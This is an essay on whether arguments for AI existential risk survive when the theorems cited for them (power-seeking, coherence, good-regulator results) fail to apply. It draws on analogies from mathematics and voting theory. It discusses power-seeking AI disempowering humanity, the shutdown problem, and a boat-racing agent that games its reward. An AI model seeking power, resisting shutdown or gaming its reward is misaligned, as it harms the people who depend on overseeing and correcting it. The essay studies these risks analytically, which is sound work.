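# When a theorem cited for AI risk does not apply: what happens to the argument

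## Theorems, informal arguments and two opposite mistakes

People who worry that advanced artificial intelligence could endanger humanity argue mostly in ordinary prose, from premises about what companies will build and how the resulting systems will behave. At a few points, some also cite theorems about rational choice as a reason to expect that advanced AI will pursue goals, or theorems about reward-maximising agents as a reason to expect that it will seek power. Philosophers and AI researchers have since found that these theorems rest on some assumptions that real AI systems may well not meet. Some readers conclude that the case for danger therefore fails, and others that it hardly changes. Who is right depends on how much of the argument rested on the theorem.

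### What a theorem establishes

A theorem is a statement that if certain conditions, called its hypotheses, hold, then so does a certain conclusion. For example, if a whole number is divisible by four, it is even. Twelve meets the hypothesis, so it is even. Six and seven don't meet it, so nothing follows about them from this theorem, and in fact six is even and seven is odd. Someone who knew only that a number was not divisible by four would have to find out in some other way whether it was even.

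Some theorems hold in both directions (a number is divisible by ten if and only if it ends in zero), so if one side is false, the other is too. A few theorems in the AI literature have this form, so the exact wording is worth checking. But the theorem's conclusion is often narrower than the premise it was cited to support, and that premise may still be true when the conclusion is false.

In the AI literature, a theorem's hypotheses describe a mathematical model of an agent and its surroundings, and an actual system can fail to meet them in several ways. Sometimes the hypotheses are plainly false of the system. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes a result by Benson-Tilsen and Soares that assumes a world divided into discrete regions, an agent that chooses how to spread resources across them, and particular rules for how resources at one step generate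 resources at the next. No chatbot or warehouse robot works in a world like that. In other cases the hypothesis is an idealisation that a system might roughly meet. A theorem may assume an agent that always does what is best by its own measure. No physical system can do this because the computation is intractable, as Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. It takes a separate argument to show that an agent that nearly meets the hypotheses will nearly satisfy the conclusion. For systems nobody has built yet, people often don't know whether the hypotheses will hold.

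The theorem can still be correct even if it is irrelevant to alignment. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to have the goals people intend. Alexander Turner, who led the work on the best-known power-seeking theorems, added a note in May 2023 to his post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment".

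### A short argument for AI risk

Published versions of the risk argument vary in length. Grace's has three main claims. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, has four, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses six, which he takes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. The version below is shorter than some of these and keeps the steps that involve theorems.

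1. People will build highly capable AI systems.
2. Some of these systems will be goal-directed.
3. Power is useful for achieving a great many different goals.
4. Some of the systems will have goals that conflict with ours.
5. So there is a risk that such systems will disempower humanity.

The first four lines are the premises of an informal argument, and the fifth is its conclusion. A person can be more or less confident in each premise, and the strength of the conclusion varies accordingly. Each premise needs good support, which might come from a theorem but might equally come from experience, economics or plain reasoning about means and ends.

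People usually defend premise 1 on economic grounds, and nobody cites a theorem for it. Tarsney notes that a system that carries out complex plans by itself can replace human labour, which could make it enormously valuable.

In premise 2, a system is goal-directed if it reliably acts to bring about particular outcomes across varied situations. For example, a commuter who means to be at work by nine takes the train, or the bus if no train comes, and walks if the bus is full. Her neighbour, who walks to the station every morning out of habit and goes home if the gate is shut, is much less goal-directed. Goal-directedness comes in degrees. Grace illustrates this with an ordinary thermostat, then one that also works the windows, and finally a system that upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees. The risk argument needs systems some way along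 that scale, but nobody has established how far.

Grace gives three reasons to expect goal-directed systems: goal-directed behaviour is likely to be valuable, training may produce it even when nobody intended it, and "coherence arguments" may imply that a system with some goal-directedness will acquire more. Only the coherence arguments draw on theorems.

An expected-utility maximiser is an agent whose choices fit a certain pattern. There is some way of assigning numbers, called utilities, to outcomes such that the agent always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value, written

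$$\sum_o p(o)\,u(o)$$

where $p(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ under that option and $u(o)$ is its utility. Suppose a man rates a dry walk with his hands free at 10, a walk with an umbrella at 8 whatever the weather, and a soaking at 0. If the chance of rain is 30%, leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, so he takes it. If the chance is 10%, leaving it is worth 9, so he doesn't. He need not do any sums; it is enough that his choices come out as if he had. As Tarsney stresses, the definition puts no limit on what the agent wants. Any ranking of final outcomes will do.

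A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for something no better than the $5 membership. If the assistant cares only about money and gym access, it has pursued a dominated strategy. If it also likes talking to the gym's sales bot, perhaps it hasn't, because the definition depends on what the agent cares about.

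The coherence argument connects the two notions: advanced AI will avoid dominated strategies, and will therefore be an expected-utility maximiser. Summarising work by the philosopher Adam Bales, Harris sets out three claims that would let people predict AI behaviour this way: that AI will avoid exploitation (trades that leave it with a sure loss), that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what expected-utility maximisers will do. Bales rejects all three. Only the second is the kind of claim a theorem could settle, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley has argued that the theorems people cite for it do not establish it. There is also a gap between the argument's conclusion and premise 2, which is about goal-directedness and doesn't mention utilities. Grace describes a system made of a huge number of if-then rules that reliably tidies a house, and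 so tends to produce a certain outcome without maximising anything.

The idea behind premise 3 is instrumental convergence, the claim that a few means, such as resources and survival, serve most final goals, and that agents will therefore widely pursue them. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. For example, three friends who are saving to open a bakery, sail round the world and give to famine relief have different goals, but all of them want more money. The stock example for AI, which Tarsney takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is a machine sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is dead.

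Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) made this case in prose. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) later proved a result of this kind, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, for optimal agents in a standard simplified model of decision-making. Writers on AI risk rely on such proofs to very different degrees. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, states instrumental convergence as an informal hypothesis and cites Turner's work in a footnote as a formal version of a similar argument. Hadshar relies on it more, citing "formal proofs" together with conceptual arguments as grounds for a stronger expectation that some AI systems will seek power.

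Premise 4 rests mainly on evidence from training AI systems. Hadshar recounts how OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to go round in a circle, crashing and catching fire, because this scored more than finishing the race. Some theoretical results also derive this sort of failure from assumptions about a model, but they play a smaller part. Thorstad points out that instrumental convergence is also used to support this premise, because authors argue that it is hard to find useful goals for which power would *not* be valuable. So if a power-seeking theorem fails to apply, that may weaken premise 4 as well as premise 3.

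The step from the premises to the conclusion has a separate weakness, which no theorem about the usefulness of power would fix. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The claim that an agent will take power at everyone else's expense is much stronger than the claim that power is useful to it, and the argument needs something close to the stronger claim to reach disempowerment.

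### Two mistakes

It is a mistake to conclude that premise 3 is a mathematical fact about AI because researchers have proved that optimal agents tend to seek power. The proof covers only agents and environments of a specified kind, and whether future AI systems are of that kind has to be answered empirically. Tarsney considers the power-seeking theorems valuable, but thinks that results which depend on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to a claim meant to hold for a wide range of both. Hadshar is careful to claim only that the proofs hold for "various kinds" of AI systems.

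Suppose someone else checks the hypotheses, finds that no real system meets them, and concludes that premise 3 is false, or that the whole worry about AI rested on an error. This is overcorrection, the mistake of thinking an argument or its conclusion is refuted because a theorem cited for it does not apply. It is like deciding that six is odd because four doesn't divide it. People who make either this mistake or the opposite one are treating the premise and the theorem as the same claim.

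The more careful critics don't treat a failed argument for a claim as proof that the claim is false. Tarsney calls the case that Thorstad and another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, make against instrumentally convergent power-seeking "primarily negative", meaning that they find a lack of support for the claim but do not offer a full argument that it is false. Thorstad likewise concludes that the leading arguments "do not establish" what the risk argument needs. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) avoids both mistakes. It says that coherence arguments don't imply that advanced AI must be coherent or goal-directed, but that they do appear to suggest some pressure in that direction.

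By Grace's account, readers of the critics are not always so careful. The AI researcher Rohin Shah had argued that coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behaviour, since any behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function. Grace accepts this but objects to what people conclude from it. She argues that Shah's point is about logical implication, while predicting AI depends on how the probabilities shift, and a consideration that rules nothing out can still make some behaviour much more likely. She thinks people commonly and wrongly believe that Shah's argument removes the pressure towards goal-directedness. She doesn't count how many people believe this, so the claim is best read as the impression of someone close to the debate.

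Governments have begun to act on arguments for AI risk. Thorstad mentions the international summit that the British government convened in 2023 and SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed the following year, and describes both as directed at existential risk from AI. An official who hears that "the theorem behind AI risk has been debunked" might reasonably stop funding work on it. Whether that would be a good decision depends on what else supported the premise. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that everything else in the argument holds, and a 90% chance that premise 3 holds given the rest, which makes 27% overall. She then learns that the theorem she relied on for premise 3 does not apply. If she had other good reasons for the premise, her confidence in it might fall to 60%, and the total to 18%. If the theorem was nearly all she had, her confidence returns to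 what it was before she knew of the theorem, say 5%, and the total drops to 1.5%. Dropping the total to zero would be a small error in the second case, but in the first it would ignore an 18% risk.

But defenders of the risk argument can also misuse the charge of "overcorrection". When a theorem does not apply, a defender can reply that it was only ever an illustration and that the real reasons lie elsewhere, without ever saying what they are. This protects a premise that may have no support left. Thorstad asks that a strong claim come with a correspondingly strong argument, and it seems fair to ask this of a defender whose theorem does not apply. If she can name another reason for the premise, people can examine it on its merits. Otherwise, the critic has shown that the premise lacks adequate support, though not that it is false.

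## What follows when a cited theorem does not apply

Overcorrection usually begins when someone supports a premise about AI with a theorem of the form "if H, then C", where H is the hypotheses and C is the conclusion, and a critic shows that real systems do not meet H. A reader then makes three invalid inferences: that C is false of real systems, that the premise is therefore false, and that there is therefore no danger.

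### Two fallacies

Inferring "not C" from "not H" is a fallacy called denying the antecedent (the "if" part of a conditional). An example is concluding that six is odd because four doesn't divide it.

The other fallacy is the argument from fallacy, concluding that a claim is false because someone has argued for it badly. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct even though the method is invalid. A teacher who marked the answer wrong because of the method would be denying the antecedent, with "the argument is sound" in place of H: if the argument is sound, its conclusion is true; the argument is not sound; therefore its conclusion is false.

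Critics of the theorems in the AI literature mostly say that the theorems don't describe real AI systems, rather than claiming to have found errors in the proofs. An informal argument that cites such a theorem needs the premise, often unstated, that real systems meet H, and the critics attack this premise. If they are right, the informal argument is unsound as it stands. That leaves open whether C is true of real systems and whether AI is dangerous, because an argument with a false premise can still have a true conclusion.

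### Removing support and supplying contrary evidence

The logic so far doesn't determine how much a reader should change her mind. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock studied reasoning that makes a conclusion reasonable, even though further information could oblige someone to take it back. Unlike a valid proof, the step from a theorem about a model to a claim about future AI is reasoning of this kind, because somebody has to judge that the AI will resemble the model.

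Pollock calls information that forces such a retreat a defeater and distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false. If someone has concluded from seeing many white swans that all swans are white, a black swan in Australia is a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference, but not a reason to think the conclusion false. In Pollock's example, an ornithologist, Herbert, says that not all swans are white, and then Simon, who is very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is a reason to stop relying on Herbert, but not a reason to think that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident.

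A critic who shows that real systems do not meet a theorem's hypotheses is in Simon's position. To rebut the premise that power is useful for a great many goals, she would need evidence about goals and power, such as evidence that most of the goals an AI is likely to have are easy to achieve with very little power. Pollock also holds that a conclusion stands as long as at least one undefeated argument supports it. So a critic who has shown that the theorem does not apply still has to answer any other arguments given for the premise.

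Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, drew a similar distinction within mathematics. He wrote the work as a conversation in an imaginary classroom about Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, the formula is

$$V - E + F = 2$$

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, so it fits the formula V − E + F = 2. The teacher offers a proof that goes back to the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy. The teacher imagines that the solid is hollow and made of rubber, cuts out one face, and stretches the rest flat. This lowers V − E + F by one, so the teacher now has to show that it equals 1. The teacher then draws diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total doesn't change. Finally, the teacher removes the triangles one by one,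 claiming that each removal takes away either a face and an edge, or a face, two edges and a corner, which also leaves the total unchanged. The last remaining triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

A pupil points out that taking a triangle from the middle of the network, like a piece from a jigsaw, removes a face without removing any edges or corners. So the teacher's claim about triangles is false for the cube, but the cube still satisfies Euler's formula. Lakatos calls this a local counterexample. The teacher says that it is a criticism of "the proof, but not of the conjecture", and then tries to repair the proof.

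Another pupil describes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. This solid has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces is 4, not 2. Nobody can stretch it flat after cutting out one face, so it is a counterexample to the first step of the proof as well as to the formula. Lakatos calls a case that refutes the conjecture itself a global counterexample.

In these terms, a capable AI system that does not meet a theorem's hypotheses is a local counterexample to any argument that assumed such systems would meet them. Finding out whether it is also a global counterexample requires looking at how the system behaves.

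### Kempe and the four-colour theorem

The four-colour conjecture was that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. According to *The four colour theorem* in MacTutor, the University of St Andrews' history of mathematics, a student called Francis Guthrie seems to have proposed it first, and it had reached the mathematician Augustus De Morgan by 1852. In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a London barrister who had studied mathematics at Cambridge, published a proof that won him great acclaim.

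Kempe's method starts from a map on which every country but one already has a colour. Suppose the blank country has four neighbours, which are red, yellow, green and blue in that order around it. If no unbroken chain of red and green countries connects the red neighbour to the green one, we can swap the colours of the red neighbour and all the countries that such chains do connect to it. The red neighbour turns green, the green neighbour stays green, and the blank country can be red. If there is such a chain, it cuts the yellow neighbour off from the blue one, and the same swap works with yellow and blue. This is all correct, but a blank country may have five neighbours, and for that case Kempe made two swaps at once, which can interfere with each other even though each works by itself.

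Nobody publicly pointed this out for eleven years. In 1890 Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, produced a map on which Kempe's process fails, as Sipka recounts in *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem*. Heawood described his own paper as "rather destructive than constructive", although he also proved in it that five colours are always enough. Kempe reported the error to the London Mathematical Society himself and said that he couldn't correct it.

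Heawood's map was a local counterexample. Kempe's procedure couldn't colour it with four colours, but it could be coloured with four in another way. So in 1891 mathematicians had neither a proof of the conjecture nor a map that needed five colours. The evidence for the conjecture then slowly improved. By 1922 Philip Franklin had shown that four colours are enough for every map with up to 25 regions, and others raised this to 35 by 1940 and 95 by 1976. In 1963, when there was still no general proof, Lakatos called the proposition "hitherto corroborated". MacTutor dates the full proof to 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used Kempe's chains to reduce the problem to around 1,500 configurations and 1,200 hours of computer time to work through the details. Anyone who took Heawood's paper to show that some maps need five colours would have been wrong, but nobody could have proved this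 for 86 years.

### Cauchy and sums of continuous functions

It would be a mistake to take from Kempe's story that claims usually survive the failure of their proofs. In his textbook of 1821, Cauchy stated that if a series of continuous functions converges, its sum is also continuous. (Roughly, a function is continuous if its graph has no jumps.) The Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel wrote in 1826 that the theorem seemed to him to admit exceptions. Christopher Hollings, of Oxford's Mathematical Institute, quotes the series that Abel gave as an example:

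$$\sin x - \tfrac{1}{2}\sin 2x + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3x - \cdots$$

Every term of the series is continuous. For x between −π and π the series adds up to x/2, so the sum approaches π/2 as x approaches π. But at π itself every term is zero, so the sum is 0. The series therefore converges everywhere, but its sum jumps at π. On the usual reading of Cauchy, this is a global counterexample, and his claim was false.

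Cauchy's statement lacked a condition that mathematicians now call uniform convergence. Write $r_n(x)$ for the error that remains after adding up the first $n$ terms at the point $x$. Ordinary convergence means that at each point the error eventually becomes as small as anyone likes, though some points may need many more terms than others. Uniform convergence means that one number of terms, $N$, is enough for all the points at once. Hollings shows that the only difference is the order in which $N$ and $x$ appear:

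$$\text{ordinary:}\quad \forall \varepsilon > 0 \;\; \forall x \;\; \exists N : \; n > N \Rightarrow |r_n(x)| < \varepsilon$$

$$\text{uniform:}\quad \forall \varepsilon > 0 \;\; \exists N \;\; \forall x : \; n > N \Rightarrow |r_n(x)| < \varepsilon$$

Abel's series needs more and more terms as x gets closer to π, so no single N works for every x. Gregory Currie, writing about Lakatos, says that if a global counterexample contradicts no stated premise of the proof, it must contradict a hidden assumption, and that mathematicians usually repair the theorem by adding this assumption as a condition. Modern versions of Cauchy's theorem require uniform convergence.

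Cauchy restated his theorem in 1853, and *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms* (2017) describes a long debate about whether he was changing his hypothesis or only clarifying it. If he had meant the stronger condition all along, then the 1821 theorem was true but did not apply to Abel's series, which never met its hypothesis.

The repaired theorem is a good test of the rule about denying the antecedent. Abel's series doesn't converge uniformly, and its sum has a jump. Another series, whose first $n$ terms add up to $nx(1-x)^n$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, doesn't converge uniformly either. The graph of its first $n$ terms always has a hump near the left-hand end, which gets narrower as $n$ grows but never gets lower. Yet at every point the total shrinks to 0 as $n$ grows, so the sum of the whole series is 0 everywhere, which is continuous. A student who knows only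 that a series doesn't converge uniformly therefore can't tell whether its sum is continuous.

### How far confidence should fall

Mathematicians are more confident of some unproved claims than others. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, says that they are extremely confident of Goldbach's conjecture and somewhat less confident of the Riemann hypothesis. He argues that they revise these judgments in a broadly Bayesian way, responding to new evidence roughly as probability theory recommends. A premise about AI can be judged in the same way when the theorem cited for it does not apply.

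This is easiest to do with odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how many times more likely that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a reader starts at 20% for some premise, then reads a theorem that she thinks is worth a factor of 4 and a separate informal argument that she thinks is worth a factor of 3. She would give the theorem a larger factor if she were sure it applied to real systems. Together, the theorem and the argument multiply her odds by 12, which makes them 12 to 4, or 75%.

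| What still supports the premise | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem and informal argument | 1 × 4 × 3 to 4 | 75% |
| Informal argument only | 1 × 3 to 4 | 43% |
| Theorem only | 1 × 4 to 4 | 50% |
| Neither | 1 to 4 | 20% |

When she learns that the theorem does not apply, its factor goes from 4 to 1, and she ends up at 43%. If the informal argument fails as well, she is back at 20%. To go below 20%, she would need evidence against the premise, which would have a factor below 1. In Pollock's terms, learning that the theorem does not apply is an undercutting defeater, which returns a factor to 1. A reader who overcorrects treats it as a rebutting defeater, which would supply a new factor below 1.

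Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that leads to the same place. Let $s$ be the chance that an argument is sound, $p$ the probability of its conclusion if it is, and $q$ the probability if it isn't. The overall probability of the conclusion is then

$$s\,p + (1 - s)\,q$$

The reader's 75% fits this if she gave the theorem a 56% chance of applying and settling the matter, and thought the premise 43% likely otherwise, since 0.56 × 1 + 0.44 × 0.43 is about 0.75. If the argument turns out to be unsound, her probability for the premise drops to $q$, which is 43% here and seldom zero.

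Ord and colleagues were mainly interested in reassuring arguments. Suppose a report estimates the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its reasoning is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Then the overall chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. Showing that an argument for safety or danger fails doesn't prove the opposite conclusion.

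Multiplying the two factors is legitimate only if the theorem and the informal argument are independent, meaning that each would be worth the same factor whether or not the reader had the other. In practice they often aren't. The reader may always have found the informal argument a bit loose and taken it seriously because a theorem seemed to confirm it. Without the theorem, she might think it worth a factor of only 1.5, which would leave her at 27%. If the informal argument got all its credibility from the theorem, it now adds nothing and she is back at 20%. In that case she had counted the theorem twice, and should have been at 50% rather than 75% before she lost it.

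Dependence can also work the other way, when a theorem is a tidier version of the informal argument and the two make mostly the same point. The informal argument alone might then multiply the odds by 6, with the theorem only doubling that. Together they still multiply the odds by 12, but without the theorem the odds are now 6 to 4, or 60%.

None of these factors comes from measurement. Corfield (2001), in *Bayesianism in Mathematics*, notes that George Pólya, the Hungarian mathematician who pioneered this way of thinking about unproved claims, would say only in which direction new information should move someone's confidence, not how far. Corfield adds that the physicist Edwin Jaynes showed that one of Pólya's main reasons for this restraint was mistaken, but the restraint still seems sensible for claims about AI systems that don't exist yet. Losing a theorem should lower confidence towards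 where it would have been without the theorem, and gives no reason to go lower than that.

### When the failure does count against the claim

"If and only if" theorems are one exception, because their conclusions fail whenever their conditions do. The von Neumann–Morgenstern expected utility theorem is an example, so an agent whose preferences violate its axioms is not an expected-utility maximiser in the theorem's sense, though it may still be goal-directed.

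A critic may also show that the hypotheses fail by pointing to an actual system, and that system may lack the predicted behaviour too. Such a system would be like the hollow cube. If the claim was that *every* highly capable AI will seek power, one highly capable AI that reliably doesn't is enough to refute it. But the premises of the risk argument are mostly about what some systems will do, or what is useful for many goals, and a single case can't refute those. It is still evidence against them, and it counts for more if the system resembles the ones people are worried about.

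Repeated failure to prove something can be evidence that it is false. Gowers gives the example of a non-artificial formula for the nth prime number. All attempts to find one have failed, and no mathematician now seriously believes one exists. Early in his career, he spent a long time trying to prove a claim about Banach spaces, and someone later found a counterexample. But the four-colour conjecture was true, even though it went without a correct proof for more than a century.

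How much the failures count against a claim depends on how likely a proof would have been if the claim were true. Suppose the reader, now at 43%, thinks a true claim would have had an 80% chance of being proved by now. Then the lack of a proof multiplies her odds by 0.2, and she should drop to 13%. If the chance was only 10%, the factor is 0.9 and she should be at about 40%. Mathematicians ought to be able to prove a precise claim about what rational agents must do if it is true, so a run of failed proofs would be evidence against it. It is much less clear that anyone should expect a proof that companies will build goal-directed systems, so the lack of one is very weak evidence against that claim.

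Finally, the failure may lower the reader's trust in the people who made the argument. If they misread a theorem, they may have been careless elsewhere. Suppose she had accepted the informal argument partly on their word, and now gives it a factor of 2 instead of 3. Her odds are then 2 to 4, or 33% instead of 43%. Critics who point to the record of changing arguments for AI risk are often asking for an adjustment like this. The adjustment can be reasonable, but even complete distrust would only lower the factor to 1 and leave her at 20%, unless she thinks these people are wrong more often than chance.

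The adjustment should also be smaller if she can check more of the argument herself. Mathematicians had good reason to be wary of Kempe's word after 1890, but they could see for themselves which part of his method of chains worked. Heawood used that part to prove the five-colour theorem in the same paper that exposed Kempe's mistake.

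## How to tell whether the argument depended on the theorem

When a cited theorem does not apply, how far a reader's confidence should fall depends on the theorem's role in the argument, and authors seldom explain that role.

### What a cited theorem can do

Some authors support a premise only by applying a theorem's conclusion to real AI systems. If those systems do not meet the theorem's hypotheses, the premise is unsupported.

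Other uses of a theorem require less of it. If someone doubts that a machine with a harmless goal could ever have a reason to stop people switching it off, one mathematical model in which a machine has such a reason largely answers the doubt, even if most real machines are unlike the model. An author may also cite a theorem to illustrate a mechanism already explained in words, as Carlsmith roughly does in his footnote about Turner's work.

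A theorem can also suggest where to look. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023) argues this about no-go theorems in physics, which prove that some goal is impossible under certain assumptions. Some philosophers take Haag's theorem to mean that physicists cannot model interacting particles, but the paper argues that much of the theorem's value lies in guiding physicists to other ways of doing so. In AI, *There are no coherence theorems*, by Thornley (posting as EJT), quotes the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on the "dozen mathematical spotlights" that point at the idea of utility. If that is what the theorems are for, losing one matters less, unless the others share the hypothesis that failed.

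Authors also use theorems to justify strong words such as "any" and "must". Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, wrote that their theorem changed model-making "from optional to compulsory". Without the theorem, an engineer could still have said that models usually help.

### Five tests

An argument depends on a theorem if, without it, some premise has too little support for the conclusion the author draws. An independent ground is a reason to accept the premise that still holds without the theorem. Five tests can help identify this dependence, though each can mislead.

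The simplest test is to cross out the theorem and everything the author infers from it, then write beside each premise the reasons that remain. In the short argument for AI risk, this leaves premise 1 (that people will build highly capable systems) untouched, and leaves premise 2 (that some will be goal-directed) with two of Grace's three reasons. The test misleads when the remaining reasons seem good only because the theorem once seemed to confirm them. It is also easy to think up a new reason and imagine that it was there all along, so it is safer to start with reasons that had already been published.

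It also helps to check whether the conclusion says that every capable agent must behave in some way or only that many will. Experience can support a claim about many agents, but no number of examples can show that every agent must behave that way, so that claim usually needs a theorem. Premise 2 needs only some systems to be goal-directed, whereas the argument about the shutdown problem, the difficulty of designing a useful agent that lets people switch it off, did depend on a theorem. An author's wording can be misleading. If she writes that agents of some kind "tend to" seek power, but then dismisses a proposed design without examining it because it is of that kind, she is assuming that all such agents must seek power.

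History can show whether people held the claim on other grounds before anyone proved the theorem. Omohundro and Bostrom argued that power is useful for most goals years before Turner and his colleagues proved their theorem, so the claim can't have depended on the proof. But the older argument may be bad, or the older claim may be weaker than the new one. Conant and Ashby write that people had often suggested that the brain works by building models of its environment, but "only as a possibility", so the history doesn't independently support their claim that the brain *must* work this way.

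Sometimes there is a weaker theorem whose hypotheses do hold. *Against the No-Go Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics* (2013) gives an example from physics. Earlier theorems were supposed to show that nobody could complete quantum mechanics by adding hidden variables, which are facts about particles that the theory leaves out. In the paper that contains his own famous theorem, the physicist John Bell first explained why the earlier ones fell far short of this. But a theorem with weaker hypotheses may also have a weaker conclusion. According to Cuffaro's *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective* (2015), Bell's result constrains "locally causal" descriptions, and turning it into a no-go theorem takes further argument. Anyone who replaces a theorem therefore has to check that the new conclusion is still strong enough for the premise.

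The remaining test is to consider a system that violates the theorem's hypothesis and ask whether it also escapes the conclusion, and whether anyone would build it. If the conclusion still holds for that system, it matters little that the hypothesis fails. If the system escapes the conclusion but is useless, companies probably won't build it, and the risk argument is only slightly weaker. A useful system that escapes matters much more, because people could build it on purpose. The answer depends on which systems are being considered. Cuffaro argues, for example, that some striking no-go theorems lose their force when the discussion turns to physical systems that people are able to build. The test can mislead people who rely too much on their imagination, because failing to think of a useful exception is only weak evidence that none exists, and publishing a theorem may prompt someone to look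 for one.

Whichever of these tests is used, a real system that nearly meets a theorem's hypotheses may still be far from satisfying its conclusion. Suppose two players play a game of 100 rounds, each choosing to cooperate or defect in every round. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and a player who defects alone gets 5 while the other gets nothing. If both are perfectly rational and know this about each other, they will defect in round 100, because no later round can be affected. They then have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they defect throughout and score 100 each.

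Now suppose each player is content to come within 1% of the best score available. If each cooperates until the other defects, both score 300. The most either could get by switching is 302, by defecting only in the last round, and 300 is within 1% of that. So players who are very nearly rational can cooperate in every round, although perfectly rational players never do.

### Arrow's theorem and approval voting

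Thornley argues in his post that no theorem establishes what the coherence argument needs. Oliver Habryka objected in the comments that someone could use the same reasoning to write a post called "there are no voting impossibility theorems", pointing out that the assumptions of Arrow's theorem don't always hold and then accusing everyone who had ever mentioned such theorems of making an error. Habryka thought people who work on voting would be justifiably annoyed.

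The economist Kenneth Arrow considered elections in which each voter ranks three or more candidates in any order she likes, and a fixed rule turns these rankings into one ranking for the whole group. We might ask three things of the rule:

- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how the voters order A and B, and not on where they put C.
- No single voter always gets her way.

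Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all three. People often cite this for the informal claim that every voting system is flawed.

Nuño Sempere replied in the thread that Arrow's theorem doesn't cover approval voting. Under approval voting, each voter ticks as many candidates as she likes, and the candidate with the most ticks wins. Voters don't submit rankings, so the theorem's hypotheses fail. Its conclusion fails too, because removing candidate C can't change whether A has more ticks than B if the ballots otherwise stay the same. Sempere said that if someone had predicted "highly defective electoral processes" from such theorems, it would be reasonable to ask whether approval voting was much better than they expected.

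Approval voting still has such problems. In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that under four conditions, with any kind of ballot, some voters' best ballot will sometimes depend on how other people vote. The conditions are that voters may have any preferences, that their votes settle the result without chance, that at least three results are possible, and that no voter is a dictator. Approval voting meets all four conditions.

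For example, suppose a voter likes Anna best, would put up with Ben, and can't stand Carl. If the other voters have given Anna 50 ticks, Ben 50 and Carl 20, she should tick only Anna, since ticking Ben as well would leave them tied. If the others have given Anna 20, Ben 50 and Carl 50, she should tick Anna and Ben, to keep Carl out. Both ballots are honest, but she can't choose between them without guessing what everyone else will do. Carl can also affect the result without winning, because if he withdraws, voters like her no longer need to tick Ben, and Anna may beat Ben.

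So we have to drop the claim that any voting system must let a third candidate's position affect how the count orders the other two. We can keep the claim that any system without chance or a dictator will sometimes reward strategic voting if three or more results are possible, but it now rests on Gibbard's theorem rather than Arrow's. Neither theorem ever supported the claim that all voting systems are about equally bad, since neither measures how often these problems arise or how much harm they do.

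Sempere also mentioned lotteries in which each candidate's chance of winning matches her share of the vote, which amounts to drawing one ballot at random and electing the person named on it. Gibbard's theorem assumes that chance plays no part in the outcome. The random ballot violates that assumption, and the theorem's conclusion is also false of it, because a voter can do no better than name her favourite. Another commenter recalled that a theorem by Hylland extends this kind of result to lotteries. Such extensions rule out most lotteries, but not this one. However, a candidate with 2% of the vote would win one election in fifty, and Gibbard himself thought that the method left too much to chance. Hardly anyone proposes it for real elections, so it is a much less useful exception to Gibbard's theorem than approval voting is to Arrow's.

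Habryka answered that he knew about the gap for lotteries and had picked the example for that reason. He welcomed people pointing out such gaps but objected to a title that denied that the theorems exist. Sempere admitted that the parallel was imperfect, because approval voting is a known and decent system and nobody has a comparable example of a friendly AI. I expect the parallel would be much stronger with such an example.

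### The good regulator theorem and its successors

For voting, a second theorem already covered the case the first one left out. But researchers had to prove a new theorem for the claim that a capable agent must have an internal model of its surroundings. That claim matters to AI risk because an agent that can predict the results of its actions can plan.

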